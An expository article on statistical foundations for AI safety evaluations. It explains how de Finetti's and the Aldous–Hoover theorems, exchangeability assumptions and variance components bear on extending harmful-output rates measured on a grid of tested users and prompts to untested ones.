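# Does the Aldous–Hoover theorem justify extending sampled AI safety evaluations to new prompts and users?

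## The inference from tested prompts and users to untested ones

A safety evaluation of a language model measures how often the model produces output that its developer or a regulator would consider harmful, such as instructions for making a weapon or encouragement of self-harm. The evaluation covers only a sample, because people send a widely used model far more prompts than anyone could test beforehand. A decision about release therefore usually depends on a rate that nobody has observed. Probability theory has several results on when a sample supports a claim about such a rate. One of them, the Aldous–Hoover theorem, concerns random tables whose rows and columns come in no particular order, and evaluation data have roughly this form.

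Suppose a developer recruits 50 people and gives each the same 200 prompts. Each person starts a conversation with each prompt and continues in their own words, so the same prompt can lead to a harmful conversation for one person and a harmless one for another. A judge reads the 10,000 conversations and marks 300 as harmful. The developer wants to state the rate of harmful conversations for everyone else, including on prompts that none of the 50 tried.

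The results fill an *evaluation grid*, a table with one row per user and one column per prompt, where each cell is 1 if the model's output was harmful and 0 if not. The *harmful-output rate* is the share of outputs judged harmful under a stated distribution of prompts, users and sampled responses, and "3 percent" has no definite meaning without that distribution. The *fixed-set rate* is the harmful-output rate for exactly these 50 people and 200 prompts, with every pair weighted equally. The 300 harmful cells only give an estimate of it, because the model picks its words partly at random and a second run would give a somewhat different count. The *generalized rate* is the harmful-output rate for the wider population from which the developer drew the people and prompts. Running the same grid a hundred times would give a very precise estimate of the fixed-set rate but leave the generalized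 rate uncertain, since every run uses the same people and prompts.

For question-and-answer tests, *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", on the questions in a test, from "generalized accuracy", on the broader universe of similar questions. It notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. To estimate generalized accuracy, an analyst has to assume something about where the questions came from. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) assumes that they came at random from a "(hypothetical, infinite, unseen) super-population". Most test prompts were not drawn from such a population, and it is hard to say when an analyst may treat them as if they were.

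### Exchangeability

A collection of random outcomes is *exchangeable* if reordering the outcomes does not change their joint probability distribution. For example, someone secretly picks one of two coins with equal probability and tosses it twice. The first coin lands heads 10 percent of the time and the second 50 percent. The probability of heads then tails is the average of 0.1 × 0.9 and 0.5 × 0.5, which is 0.17. Tails then heads has the same probability, which is all that exchangeability requires for two tosses.

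Exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence. Independent tosses of a single known coin are exchangeable, but exchangeable tosses can be dependent. Suppose we pick one of two coins at random, one that lands heads 10 percent of the time and one that lands heads 50 percent of the time, and toss it twice. The tosses are exchangeable, and each has a 0.3 probability of landing heads. If they were independent, the probability of two heads would be 0.09, but it is 0.13, the average of 0.01 and 0.25. A head on the first toss raises the probability of a head on the second from 0.30 to about 0.43, because it is evidence that we picked the 50-percent coin.

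*Redesigning quantum theory* (2026) gives Pólya's urn as a famous example of the difference between the two. An urn holds one red ball and one white ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it, and adds another of the same colour, which makes that colour more likely on the next draw. Although the contents of the urn keep changing, every ordering of the same draws has the same probability. For example, the probability of red, red, white is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and the probability of white, red, red is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12. The denominators are always 2, 3, 4 and so on, and each numerator depends only on how many balls of each colour have been drawn so far.

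Order does matter when conditions change during the test. If the developer repairs a faulty safety filter halfway through, harmful outputs will tend to fall in the first half, so a sequence with its harmful outputs at the start is more probable than the same sequence reversed.

### De Finetti's theorem

The hidden choice of a coin looks like a special device, but every infinite exchangeable sequence of yes/no outcomes behaves as if it had arisen in that way, as the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed in *La prévision* (1937). Let X₁, X₂, … be such a sequence, with 1 for a harmful output and 0 for a harmless one. Then there is a probability distribution μ on the numbers between 0 and 1 such that, for every n and every particular string of n outcomes containing s ones,

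$$P(X_1=x_1,\dots,X_n=x_n)=\int_0^1 \theta^{s}(1-\theta)^{n-s}\,d\mu(\theta).$$

Here θ is a hidden rate. Given θ, the outcomes are independent, each harmful with probability θ, and the integral averages over the possible values of θ, weighted by μ. In the two-coin example, μ puts weight one half on 0.1 and one half on 0.5. For the urn, μ is uniform from 0 to 1, and the integral of θ²(1 − θ) is 1/12, as expected. The hidden rate can be understood as the long-run share of harmful outcomes. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) explains that the share of ones in the first n outcomes converges, with probability one, to a random limit whose distribution is μ. When outcomes can take more than two values, a hidden random distribution, called the *directing distribution*, replaces θ, and the observations are independent draws from it. For yes/no outcomes, θ completely determines this distribution.

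The sequence has to be infinite, or at least *extendible*, meaning that it could be continued indefinitely with the same symmetry. Suppose someone opens two envelopes in random order, and exactly one contains a harmful output. The two results are exchangeable, but no mixture of coins can reproduce them, because every coin, however biased, can give the same result twice. A version of the theorem holds approximately for finite sequences, with an error that mathematicians can bound. A developer with millions of users is close to the infinite case.

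The theorem also explains how tested outputs can carry information about untested ones. Under exchangeability, both depend on the same unknown θ, so test results change the forecast by changing one's beliefs about θ. In the two-coin example, 20 tosses with two heads leave the 50-percent coin with a probability below one in a thousand, and the forecast for the next toss falls from 30 percent to just over 10. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, observe that if one takes an assumption of independence literally, the probability of the next outcome, given all the earlier ones, is just its original probability, so no amount of testing could change the forecast.

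The covariance between any two outcomes measures how much they share. It equals the variance of the hidden mean, a known result restated in *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences* (Lin, Frei and de la Peña, 2026). With the two coins, both are 0.04. If we knew θ exactly, both would be zero, and further outcomes would teach us nothing more about θ.

Rougier (2015), in *Exchangeability, the 'Histogram Theorem', and population inference*, analyses a simple rule for forecasting from observed frequencies, which is to add one to each count. Suppose 200 different people each hold one conversation with the model and 6 of the conversations turn out harmful. The rule forecasts a probability of 7/202, or about 3.5 percent, that the next one will be harmful. To judge the rule's accuracy, the developer considers how likely 7 harmful conversations out of 201 seemed before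 the test, compared with 6 out of 201. If neither result seemed more than 1.2 times as likely as the other, Rougier's theorem puts the rule's forecast within 10 percentage points of the one implied by the developer's prior beliefs. That margin is too wide to be useful for a rate near 3 percent. An intermediate step in the proof gives a tighter bound. It keeps the two forecasts within a factor of 1.2 of each other, so the forecast implied by the prior beliefs lies between about 2.9 and 4.2 percent.

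After 200 conversations with no harmful ones, the rule gives a probability of 1/202 that the next one will be harmful. But a developer who was already confident that the model is safe would have thought 0 harmful conversations in 201 much more probable than 1 in 201, so the guarantee is weak for that developer. When harms are rare, exchangeability alone does not determine the forecast, which still depends on prior beliefs.

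Those beliefs matter less as data accumulate. *Redesigning quantum theory* presents the theorem as an account of how people with different initial opinions should come to agree through repeated experiments. A developer and a sceptical regulator could come to agree in this way if neither had ruled out the true rate at the start and both accepted the same sequence as exchangeable. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* goes further and credits the theorem with solving Hume's problem of induction, the problem of why the future should resemble the past. This seems too generous, because the theorem only gives the consequences of placing tomorrow's outcome in the same exchangeable sequence as yesterday's, and anyone who does that has already assumed the resemblance.

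### Judgement and random sampling

In *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference*, Lindley and Novick (1979) complain that standard statistical procedures concentrate on the data and tend to leave out how the data relate to the case the inference will be applied to. For them, inference goes from a set of observed units to another unit, which has to be exchangeable with the observed ones. One can defend that assumption on two quite different grounds.

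De Finetti justifies exchangeability by judgement. A person treats units as exchangeable when they know of no difference between the units that bears on the outcome. Fortini and Petrone stress that exchangeability in this sense expresses an agent's information and is not a physical property of the sequence. Rougier more bluntly describes it as a choice to ignore everything about the population except the values in the sample. That can be a sensible choice, but a developer usually knows a good deal that is awkward to ignore. The 50 people volunteered, perhaps for pay, and knew they were taking part in a test. Employees wrote the prompts, quite possibly with particular harms in mind.

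A narrower judgement is often easier to defend. The developer might regard medical prompts as exchangeable among themselves, and coding prompts likewise, but not regard the two kinds as exchangeable with each other. Suppose 150 of the 200 prompts concern coding and produce harm 1 percent of the time, while the other 50 concern medicine and produce it 9 percent of the time. The overall rate in the grid is then 3 percent. If the public asked about medicine half the time and coding the other half, the rate would be 5 percent, even with the model unchanged and both group rates correct.

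The data alone do not determine which judgement is right. Lindley and Novick show this with 80 imaginary patients, 40 of whom received a treatment. Half of the treated patients recovered, against 40 percent of the untreated, yet among both men and women the recovery rate was ten percentage points higher for the untreated. The doctor had given the treatment mostly to men, who recover more often with or without it. Lindley and Novick therefore advise against the treatment for a new patient, even one whose sex is unknown. They then keep the same numbers but replace the treatment with a white variety of plant, recovery with a high yield, and sex with whether the plant grew tall. In this case the overall comparison is the right guide and favours sowing the white variety, because the plant's height is not fixed when the farmer chooses the seed but depends on the variety. The same table supports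 opposite advice only because the new unit relates differently to the old ones in the two cases.

Random sampling gives a stronger reason to assume exchangeability. If the developer has a list of all the units of interest and draws from it so that every selection of a given size is equally likely, exchangeability holds by design. The draw does not depend on who the users are or what the prompts contain, so nobody has to judge whether those things matter. Lindley and Novick accept that random sampling lets an analyst assume complete exchangeability. More elaborate designs give some units a higher chance of selection. The raw sample then over-represents those units, but the analyst knows by how much and can correct this with weights.

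Few tests of language models have this justification. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmarks, found that 27.0 percent used convenience sampling, which means taking whatever items are available, and only 17.1 percent used random or stratified sampling. One of its examples is a benchmark that reuses questions from a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The exam's writers will have picked numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so the questions may be a poor guide to problems with harder numbers.

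Collecting more data does not correct a biased sample. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which responses that a participant had rejected were about twice as likely to be sampled as other responses, but the analysis treated the sample as random. The resulting bias was about as large as in a typical online opt-in survey. It persisted as the sample grew, so the 95 percent intervals narrowed around the wrong value and contained the true one much less than 95 percent of the time. According to the paper, the labels alone are not enough to detect such selection or to check whether a correction for it has worked. This bias is mild by the standards of safety testing, where people often choose prompts because they expect them to cause problems.

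Even a perfect random sample supports conclusions only about the list it was drawn from. A developer can list last month's accounts and conversations but not next month's, so extending the results from one to the other requires a judgement, however careful the sampling was. In an evaluation grid, cells in the same row share a person and cells in the same column share a prompt, so one cannot shuffle all 10,000 cells individually as if they were coin tosses. The Aldous–Hoover theorem therefore takes the place of de Finetti's, because it involves reordering whole rows and whole columns instead. In each practical case, the inference still depends on whether the tested users and prompts belong to one exchangeable collection with the untested ones.

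## What the Aldous–Hoover theorem says and what it leaves open

Renumbering the 50 people in the developer's test shuffles the rows of the evaluation grid, and renumbering the 200 prompts shuffles its columns. A random grid is *separately exchangeable* if its probability distribution stays the same when its rows are put in any order and its columns are put in any order. This is much weaker than exchangeability of all 10,000 conversations. Some people can get harmful answers far more often than others, and some prompts can be far more dangerous than others, as long as the numbering does not indicate which ones.

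Diaconis and Janson (2007), in *Graph limits and exchangeable random graphs*, trace the question of what such grids can look like to two-way analysis of variance, a method of dividing the variation in a table between its rows and its columns. Early researchers expected a formula like de Finetti's, perhaps with a double integral instead of a single one, but the answer was more complicated. Douglas Hoover, a logician, proved it in a 1979 manuscript that remains unpublished. The probabilist David Aldous (1981) independently proved it by quite different methods in *Representations for partially exchangeable arrays of random variables*. Mathematicians who study very large networks later found much the same structure separately, and Austin (2008), in *On exchangeable random variables and the statistics of large graphs and hypergraphs*, remarked that the connection had gone largely unappreciated.

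### The formula and its four inputs

Let X_ij be the outcome for user i and prompt j in a grid with infinitely many rows and columns. In the version that Donald and Swanson (2025), in *An Aldous-Hoover type representation for row exchangeable arrays*, use, the grid is separately exchangeable if and only if some function g exists such that the whole grid has the same distribution as

$$X_{ij}=g(\alpha,\beta_i,\eta_j,\lambda_{ij}),$$

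where α, every β_i, every η_j and every λ_ij are independent random numbers, each uniform between 0 and 1.

It is easy to show that any grid that comes from the formula is separately exchangeable. Renumbering the users, for instance, only reorders the β's, and since these are independent and have the same distribution, no probability changes. It is hard to prove the converse, that every separately exchangeable grid comes from the formula.

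The number α, the *shared factor*, enters every cell. In a safety grid it stands for whatever all the conversations have in common: the model version, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the grader and the week of testing. The number β_i stands for what is particular to user i, such as persistence or a habit of steering conversations towards certain topics, and η_j does the same for prompt j. The number λ_ij covers everything else, including how user i happened to respond to prompt j and the model's random choice of words. The function g can combine these inputs in any way, so the formula applies even if a nurse gets much further than other people with medical prompts but no further with coding prompts.

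The test's design determines which input a feature belongs to. If one judge marks all 10,000 conversations, the judge's leniency is part of α. If each user has a different judge, that judge's leniency is part of β_i. If the developer picks a judge at random for each conversation, the effect of that choice is part of λ_ij, and only the makeup of the pool of judges stays in α.

A small example shows how g produces a grid. Suppose 80 percent of users are casual (β below 0.8) and the rest are persistent, and 90 percent of prompts are ordinary (η below 0.9) and the rest are borderline. For the better of two model versions (α below 0.5), the chance of a harmful conversation is as follows.

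| | Ordinary prompt | Borderline prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Casual user | 1% | 15% |
| Persistent user | 1% | 45% |

For the worse version, where α is 0.5 or above, every chance in the table doubles. The function g equals 1 if λ_ij is below the relevant chance and 0 otherwise.

In this example, α = 0.3, so the table applies as it stands. User 1 is casual (β = 0.35) and user 2 is persistent (β = 0.91). Prompt 1 is ordinary (η = 0.42) and prompt 2 is borderline (η = 0.95). The cell inputs are λ₁₁ = 0.62, λ₁₂ = 0.28, λ₂₁ = 0.07 and λ₂₂ = 0.37. User 1's conversation on prompt 2 is harmless because 0.28 is above the threshold of 0.15, while user 2's is harmful because 0.37 is below the threshold of 0.45. Both conversations on prompt 1 are harmless because 0.62 and 0.07 are above the threshold of 0.01. If α were 0.8 and everything else stayed the same, the threshold for user 1 on prompt 2 would rise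 to 0.30, and that conversation would be harmful too.

For the better version, the harmful-output rate over all users and prompts is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × (0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 45%), which is 3 percent. For the worse version it is 6 percent. The cells are not independent, even when the version is known. With the better version, if one user has a harmful conversation on some prompt, another user has a 15 percent chance of having one on the same prompt, because the prompt is probably borderline. The same user has about a 3.5 percent chance on a different prompt, and a different user on a different prompt still has a 3 percent chance.

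For someone who does not know the version and thinks the two equally likely, the rate is 4.5 percent, and seeing one harmful conversation raises the chance of harm to 5 percent even in a cell that shares no coordinate with it. Dependence between such cells comes only from α. *An Aldous–Hoover Theorem for Radon Distributions* (Towsner 2023) describes the representation as splitting the randomness into a global part, intermediate parts that cells share when they have a coordinate in common, and a local part.

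The example also shows why the early guess about a double integral failed. Once α is fixed, the remaining unknown is a surface of probabilities, one for each combination of β and η. In Diaconis and Janson's statement of the theorem for yes/no grids, every separately exchangeable grid is a mixture of grids that arise from such surfaces. The surface is a hidden function of two variables, and it takes the place of the single hidden number θ in de Finetti's theorem.

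### Which test designs have which symmetry

*Bayesian Models of Graphs, Arrays and Other Exchangeable Random Structures* (Orbanz and Roy, 2015) illustrates separate exchangeability with users who rate movies, where rows and columns stand for two different sets of things. In other tables, rows and columns stand for the same set. Suppose 20 models grade one another's answers, and their own, for harmfulness. Model 7 then has a row as grader and a column as the model being graded. Renumbering the models reorders rows and columns together, and a table is *jointly exchangeable* if its distribution stays the same under every such reordering. If models tend to grade their own answers leniently, the diagonal entries differ systematically from the rest. The table can still be jointly exchangeable, but it is not separately exchangeable, because shuffling only the rows would move the lenient grades off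 the diagonal. *On the representation theorem for exchangeable arrays* (Kallenberg, 1989) covers both the separate and joint forms of the theorem. In the joint form, the row and column inputs come from a single list, so model 7 has the same hidden number in both roles.

A third kind of table arises when each user writes their own messages, so one user's seventh message is unrelated to another's seventh. Donald and Swanson call a grid *row exchangeable* if its distribution stays the same when the rows are reordered and when the entries within each row are reordered, even if each row is reordered differently. Their example is a broken souvenir machine that mangles every penny it presses. Each penny has its own bias when flipped, and the machine may also tend to produce, say, pennies that favour heads. The pennies correspond to users and the flips to messages.

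For such grids the column input disappears, and Donald and Swanson prove that a grid is row exchangeable exactly when it has the distribution of

$$X_{ij}=f(\alpha,\beta_i,\lambda_{ij}).$$

The proof starts from the Aldous–Hoover formula, which applies because every row-exchangeable grid is separately exchangeable. Since each row can be reordered separately, one can move the entries of interest in different rows into columns that do not overlap. No two of these entries then share a column input, so each η in effect affects only one cell. It can be merged with that cell's λ_ij, because the digits of one uniform random number can be split to make two independent ones. Austin and Panchenko (2013), in *A hierarchical version of the de Finetti and Aldous-Hoover representations*, had already proved a theorem about tree-shaped data that includes this form as a special case.

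Yes/no outcomes have a simpler description. A distribution of rates is chosen at random, each user's rate is drawn independently from it, and each of that user's messages is harmful with that probability. Once we know a user's rate, we learn nothing more about anyone else from that user's individual messages. Row exchangeability is the stronger condition, and a full grid of shared prompts normally violates it. If prompt 31 is dangerous for everybody, the harmful cells line up in column 31, and shuffling one user's row on its own would break the alignment.

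Jung (2026) gives the rule for more elaborate designs in *Remarks on DAG exchangeability and generalized wreath products*. Two factors are *crossed* when every unit of one meets every unit of the other, like users and prompts in the full grid. A factor is *nested* in another when its numbering has meaning only within a single unit of the other, like the numbering of each user's messages. Suppose the developer sorts the prompts by type of hazard and gives all of them to every user. Prompts are then nested in hazards, and both are crossed with users. By Jung's theorem, each cell needs six inputs: one shared by all cells, and one each for the user, the hazard, the prompt, the pairing of user and hazard, and the cell itself. The pairing input would represent, for example, a chemist who gets further than other people with every prompt about chemicals.

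| Test design | Reorderings to which the grid should be indifferent | Inputs to a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Every user gets every prompt | Users; prompts | α, β_i, η_j, λ_ij |
| Each user writes their own messages | Users; messages within each user, separately | α, β_i, λ_ij |
| Models grade one another | Models, in rows and columns at once | α, two inputs from one list, one for the pair |
| Every user gets every prompt, grouped by hazard | Users; hazards; prompts within each hazard, separately | Six, as listed above |

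Jung's main example is a grid of blocks. Several testing firms might work in several languages, with each firm recruiting new testers and writing new prompts for each language. Tester 5 in a firm's French test is then a different person from tester 5 in its Hindi test, so an analyst can reorder the French testers without reordering the Hindi ones. If the firm used the same testers in both languages, that reordering would separate each person's French results from their Hindi results, and the block symmetry would fail. The analyst therefore needs to know which testers were the same person, and the table of results does not contain that information.

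These symmetries also require an unlimited number of values for every factor. That is a reasonable idealisation for users but an odd one for hazards if the developer's policy lists exactly ten. If the list is complete, there are no untested hazards to generalise to, and the developer can treat each hazard as a separate grid.

### One rate for the whole grid, and one draw of α

Suppose the full grid really is a corner of an infinite separately exchangeable one. Once α is fixed, two cells that share neither a user nor a prompt are independent, because they have no input in common. In a grid with m users and n prompts, a randomly chosen pair of cells shares a row or a column with probability at most 1/m + 1/n. When both numbers are large, nearly all pairs are therefore independent, and the share of harmful cells converges to

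$$h(\alpha)=\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 g(\alpha,x,y,z)\,dx\,dy\,dz.$$

In the example, h(α) is 3 percent for the better version and 6 percent for the worse one. Towsner describes a broader result for symmetric tables, in which sampling at random from a large enough table recovers the probability of every finite pattern, not only the average.

The untested users and prompts are further rows and columns of the same infinite grid, with the same α and g. The limit h(α), which the evaluation grid estimates, is therefore also the rate for those users and prompts. This gives the developer the mathematical justification they wanted for applying the estimate to them.

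Both the number of users and the number of prompts have to grow. Suppose the developer keeps the same 200 prompts and recruits more and more people. About 20 of the prompts should be borderline, but by chance 24 might be. The share of harmful conversations with the better version then settles at 3.4 percent, however many people take part. Similarly, in the row-exchangeable case, a million messages from one person give a very precise estimate of that person's rate but little information about anyone else's.

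The rate also differs between kinds of new cell. A new user on a prompt known to be borderline has a 21 percent chance of a harmful conversation with the better version, and a user known to be persistent has a 5.4 percent chance on a new prompt. A developer forecasting what the tested users will do next should use β_i as well as h(α).

Every cell in the grid has the same α, so the whole grid is a single observation of it. After ten million conversations with the better version, the developer would know that its rate is almost exactly 3 percent but would have learned nothing about the other version's 6 percent rate. Towsner calls a table "dissociated" if parts with no row or column in common are independent, and these are exactly the tables that need no shared factor. Once α has taken its value, every grid is dissociated, so one grid cannot show whether model versions differ enormously or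 are all alike.

To learn how the rate varies between versions, the developer needs several grids, each with its own α. If the developer treats the versions as exchangeable, de Finetti's theorem applies to the sequence of grids. Ten versions with 10,000 conversations each then provide only ten observations of how the rate varies between versions. Developers usually change a model on purpose between versions, however, so exchangeability is doubtful. It is also doubtful across weeks of testing if the public learns new ways to misuse the model over time.

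### What the symmetry cannot supply

The theorem says that a symmetry and a formula are equivalent. It cannot show that a particular grid has the symmetry, and writing down the formula for a set of test results adds no evidence that the results have the symmetry. Orbanz and Roy make a related point when they describe exchangeability as an assumption about the source of the data, not about the data. For a developer, the source is how people and prompts entered the test, and the assumption again rests on either judgement or random sampling.

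A developer can have a computer randomly renumber the rows and columns of any finished table, and the result will be exchangeable whatever the original contained. This achieves little, as Volfovsky and Airoldi (2014) show with a general result in *Sharp Total Variation Bounds for Finitely Exchangeable Arrays*. They prove that, for a finite table, every distribution with a given symmetry is a mixture of simple distributions, each of which takes a single table and gives equal probability to all its distinct rearrangements. Randomly renumbering any table produces one of these simple distributions.

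Suppose the developer's staff wrote 200 prompts, all about chemical weapons. After random renumbering, column 1 is no more likely than column 200 to hold the most dangerous prompt. But if a member of the public asks about a headache, that prompt becomes column 201, and the renumbering could never have put it among the first 200. The exchangeability covers only the prompts that were shuffled. If the developer runs 40 randomly chosen columns, it can fairly use the results to forecast the other 160. To extend the forecast to the public's prompts, the developer would have to include them in the shuffle before deciding which ones to test, which is the same as drawing the test prompts at random.

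A second limit is that the distribution of the grid does not determine g uniquely. In the example, persistent users have β at 0.8 or above. Replacing β with 1 − β throughout would put them at 0.2 or below and leave every probability in the grid unchanged. According to Diaconis and Janson, Hoover used model theory to prove that such rearrangements, which reshuffle the values of an input without changing its uniform distribution, are the only source of non-uniqueness. Orbanz and Roy add that two functions can describe the same grids even when no single rearrangement turns one into the other, so one may have to rearrange both to make them match.

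Rearranging the inputs leaves the average h(α), and therefore the harmful-output rate, unchanged, but it does not preserve interpretations of the inputs. If an analyst fits a model to the grid and gives each user a score, that score does not measure β_i, because β_i has no fixed scale or direction. The theorem also does not identify parts of α as "model version" or "grader". A risky model with a judge who overlooks half of the harmful conversations can produce the same grid as a model half as risky with a judge who overlooks none. Distinguishing these cases requires a different test, such as adding a second judge.

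The theorem also allows every possible g and gives no reason to prefer one. Orbanz and Roy list what exchangeability leaves unanswered even for sequences: which prior distribution to choose, what happens if the data do not come from that prior, and how quickly the estimates converge. They warn that an analyst with the wrong prior may become increasingly certain of a wrong answer. The same can happen with a grid. Suppose the analyst uses a model that simply adds the effects of user and prompt, but persistence matters only on borderline prompts, as in the example. More data would make the fitted effects more precise, but the forecasts for persistent users on borderline prompts would remain wrong.

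### Finite populations

Like de Finetti's theorem, the Aldous–Hoover theorem can fail for a finite population. Suppose a regulator keeps a bank of 200 prompts, of which 6 produce harmful output, and draws them one at a time without replacement. The results are exchangeable, since every order of drawing is equally likely. The first draw has a 6/200, or 3 percent, probability of being harmful, and if it is, the probability for the next falls to 5/199, or about 2.5 percent. In an infinite exchangeable sequence, a harmful result cannot make the next one less likely to be harmful, because the covariance between two outcomes equals the variance of the hidden mean, which is never negative.

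The regulator's sequence is not extendible by even one draw. If a 201st result could be added while keeping the same symmetry, any 200 of the 201 results would contain exactly six harmful ones. The count would be the same whichever result was left out, so the 201 results would have to be all harmful or all harmless. Any 200 of them would then contain either 200 harmful results or none, which contradicts the count of six.

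Grids can fail in the same way. Suppose two users each try two prompts, and exactly one of the four conversations is harmful, each with probability 1/4. This grid is separately exchangeable. But if it were a corner of an infinite grid, user 1 on prompt 1 and user 2 on prompt 2 would be independent given α, with the same chance h(α) of harm. They are never both harmful, so the average of h(α)² would be zero. Each conversation would then have zero probability of harm, which contradicts the 1/4 we started with.

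Volfovsky and Airoldi give a different example, for joint exchangeability, in which exactly one of two players beats the other. It is less conclusive than they suggest, because it rules out only formulas that treat the two players alike, and the general theorem also allows formulas that don't. If every player in an infinite tournament has a random strength and the stronger one always wins, the tournament is jointly exchangeable, and any two of its players match this example exactly.

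For a large finite population, the error depends on how much of the population the test uses. Diaconis and Freedman (1980), in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences*, consider the first k outcomes of an exchangeable sequence of length n. They prove that the distribution of these outcomes is within a distance of 2ck/n of some mixture of independent draws, where c is the number of possible values of an outcome. If there are infinitely many possible values, the bound is k(k − 1)/n. Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*, review such results and prove new bounds for a different measure of distance. These bounds do not depend on the number of possible values.

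Definitions of "distance" in these bounds vary. Bobkov (2005) defines it as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. Others use twice that number, and Diaconis and Freedman's bounds fit the doubled definition. Halving their bounds therefore gives an upper limit on the error in any probability. For 200 yes/no outcomes from a population of one million, the bound is 2 × 2 × 200/1,000,000, or 0.0008, so no probability is off by more than 0.04 percentage points. If the outcomes could take any number of values, the limit would be about 2 percentage points.

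For grids, Volfovsky and Airoldi consider m rows and n columns that form part of a larger separately exchangeable grid with r rows and q columns. Their bound is

$$1-\frac{r!}{(r-m)!\,r^{m}}\cdot\frac{q!}{(q-n)!\,q^{n}}.$$

The paper derives the bound from a matrix decomposition, but it also follows more directly from sampling with replacement. If we draw m rows and n columns at random from the larger grid, with replacement, we could keep drawing forever, so the result is a corner of an infinite separately exchangeable grid. In the formula, the larger grid corresponds to α, the chosen row to β_i and the chosen column to η_j. Unless a row or column is drawn twice, the result has the same distribution as the original m-by-n grid. The expression above is exactly the probability of a repeat, so no event's probability can differ by more than that between the two grids. The stated bound therefore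 applies to the distance without the factor of 2 that the paper includes in its bounds for sequences. The paper's rough approximation to the formula also swaps r and q.

With 50 users and 200 prompts from populations of one million each, the probability of a repeat is about 2 percent, almost entirely because of the prompts. For most purposes the developer can treat that grid as part of an infinite one. If the prompts come from a bank of 2,000, a repeat is almost certain, and the bound is too close to 1 to be useful.

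The infinite formula can still give a good estimate of the harmful-output rate when the bound is useless. The bound covers every possible statement about the grid, including whether two columns are copies of the same prompt, while the rate is only an average. If the developer draws 200 prompts at random from 2,000, the variance from the choice of prompts is about 10 percent smaller than the infinite formula implies, so the developer's margin of error would be slightly too wide. If the developer tests all 2,000, that variance is zero, and the generalized rate for that bank is the average over its prompts.

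## A full grid of people and prompts: a worked estimate and the DICES safety ratings

The theorem is easiest to apply when a developer draws both users and prompts at random from large populations and tests every pair. Exchangeability then holds by design, and the share of harmful cells estimates the rate for untested users and prompts. Suppose the developer repeats the 50-by-200 test on a newer model, and the judge marks 100 of the 10,000 conversations (1 percent) as harmful. If the conversations were independent, the standard error (the typical distance between an estimate and the true value) would be 0.10 percentage points. With plausible differences between users and between prompts, the standard error is about three times as large.

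### The standard error of the average

Let n be the number of users and m the number of prompts. Hold the shared factor α fixed, so that everything below concerns one model version and one judge, and write μ for the generalized rate h(α). User i has a personal rate over all the prompts the developer might have drawn, and a_i is the difference between that rate and μ. Similarly, b_j is the difference between μ and the rate of prompt j over all users. The outcome in a cell is then

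$$X_{ij}=\mu+a_i+b_j+e_{ij},$$

where e_ij is whatever is left over. This is only bookkeeping and does not assume that the effects of users and prompts add up. If persistent users get harmful output only from borderline prompts, that pattern goes into e_ij, along with the model's random choice of words.

The random parts are all uncorrelated. The a's and b's are independent because the β's and η's in the Aldous–Hoover formula are independent. For the leftovers, consider one user. The average of e_ij over prompts is zero, since a_i already accounts for that user's average. Two leftovers in the same row belong to different prompts, so once we fix the user they are independent with mean zero, and their covariance is zero. The same reasoning works for columns. The variances therefore simply add when we average over the grid:

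$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar X)=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{user}}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{m}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{cell}}}{nm}.$$

The three σ² terms on the right are the *variance components*. *Resampling and exchangeable arrays* (McCullagh, 2000) gives the same formula for any table with this symmetry in which cells that share no row or column are independent.

A yes/no outcome with a rate of 1 percent has a variance of 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.0099. Suppose 2 percent of this variance comes from users, 10 percent from prompts and 88 percent from within cells. Even the small shares for users and prompts correspond to large differences in how often harm occurs. Prompts would account for about 10 percent if one prompt in 11 led to harm 11 percent of the time and the rest never did. Users would account for about 2 percent if a third of them had harmful conversations 3 percent of the time and the rest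 never did.

In millionths, the three terms of the formula are 3.96 for users, 4.95 for prompts and 0.87 for cells, which add up to 9.78. The standard error is the square root of that sum, about 0.31 percentage points. The 95 percent interval runs from roughly 0.4 to 1.6 percent, whereas treating the conversations as independent gives 0.8 to 1.2 percent. The 10,000 cells give about as much precision as 1,000 independent conversations. Cells account for 88 percent of the variance in individual outcomes but only 9 percent of the variance of the average, because the average is taken over 10,000 of them.

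For the same reason, it hardly helps to collect more responses from the same pairs:

| Test | Conversations | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 users, 200 prompts | 10,000 | 0.313 |
| 200 users, 50 prompts | 10,000 | 0.465 |
| 50 users, 200 prompts, two conversations per pair | 20,000 | 0.306 at best |
| 100 users, 200 prompts | 20,000 | 0.271 |
| 50 users, 400 prompts | 20,000 | 0.262 |
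| 50 users, 200 prompts, unlimited conversations per pair | Unlimited | 0.298 at best |

The "at best" entries assume that the cell variation is all random from one conversation to the next. If some of it comes from particular users getting worse results with particular prompts, repeating the conversations does not remove that part.

A full grid is a rather inefficient way to estimate a single rate. If each of the 50 users received a different set of 200 prompts, the standard error would be 0.22 percentage points, and with 10,000 people each trying a different prompt it would be 0.10. Cheng and Barber (2026), in *Concentration Inequalities for Exchangeable Tensors and Matrix-valued Data*, found the same pattern in simulations of three-factor tables. They observed 40 percent of each table, either by keeping every cell for 40 percent of one factor's levels or by picking scattered cells at random,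 and the scattered cells gave the smallest error. They recommend sampling whole blocks mainly when one factor has far more levels than the others, though they accept that blocks are often cheaper. Cost is probably also a developer's main reason to use a grid, since recruiting 50 people is much easier than recruiting 10,000. A grid also lets an analyst separate the variation between prompts from the variation within cells, which is impossible when each prompt appears only once.

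The standard error depends on which rate the developer wants to know:

| Rate to be estimated | Sources of error | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| The same users on the same prompts | Repeat conversations | 0.09 at most |
| New users on the same prompts | Users, cells | 0.22 |
| The same users on new prompts | Prompts, cells | 0.24 |
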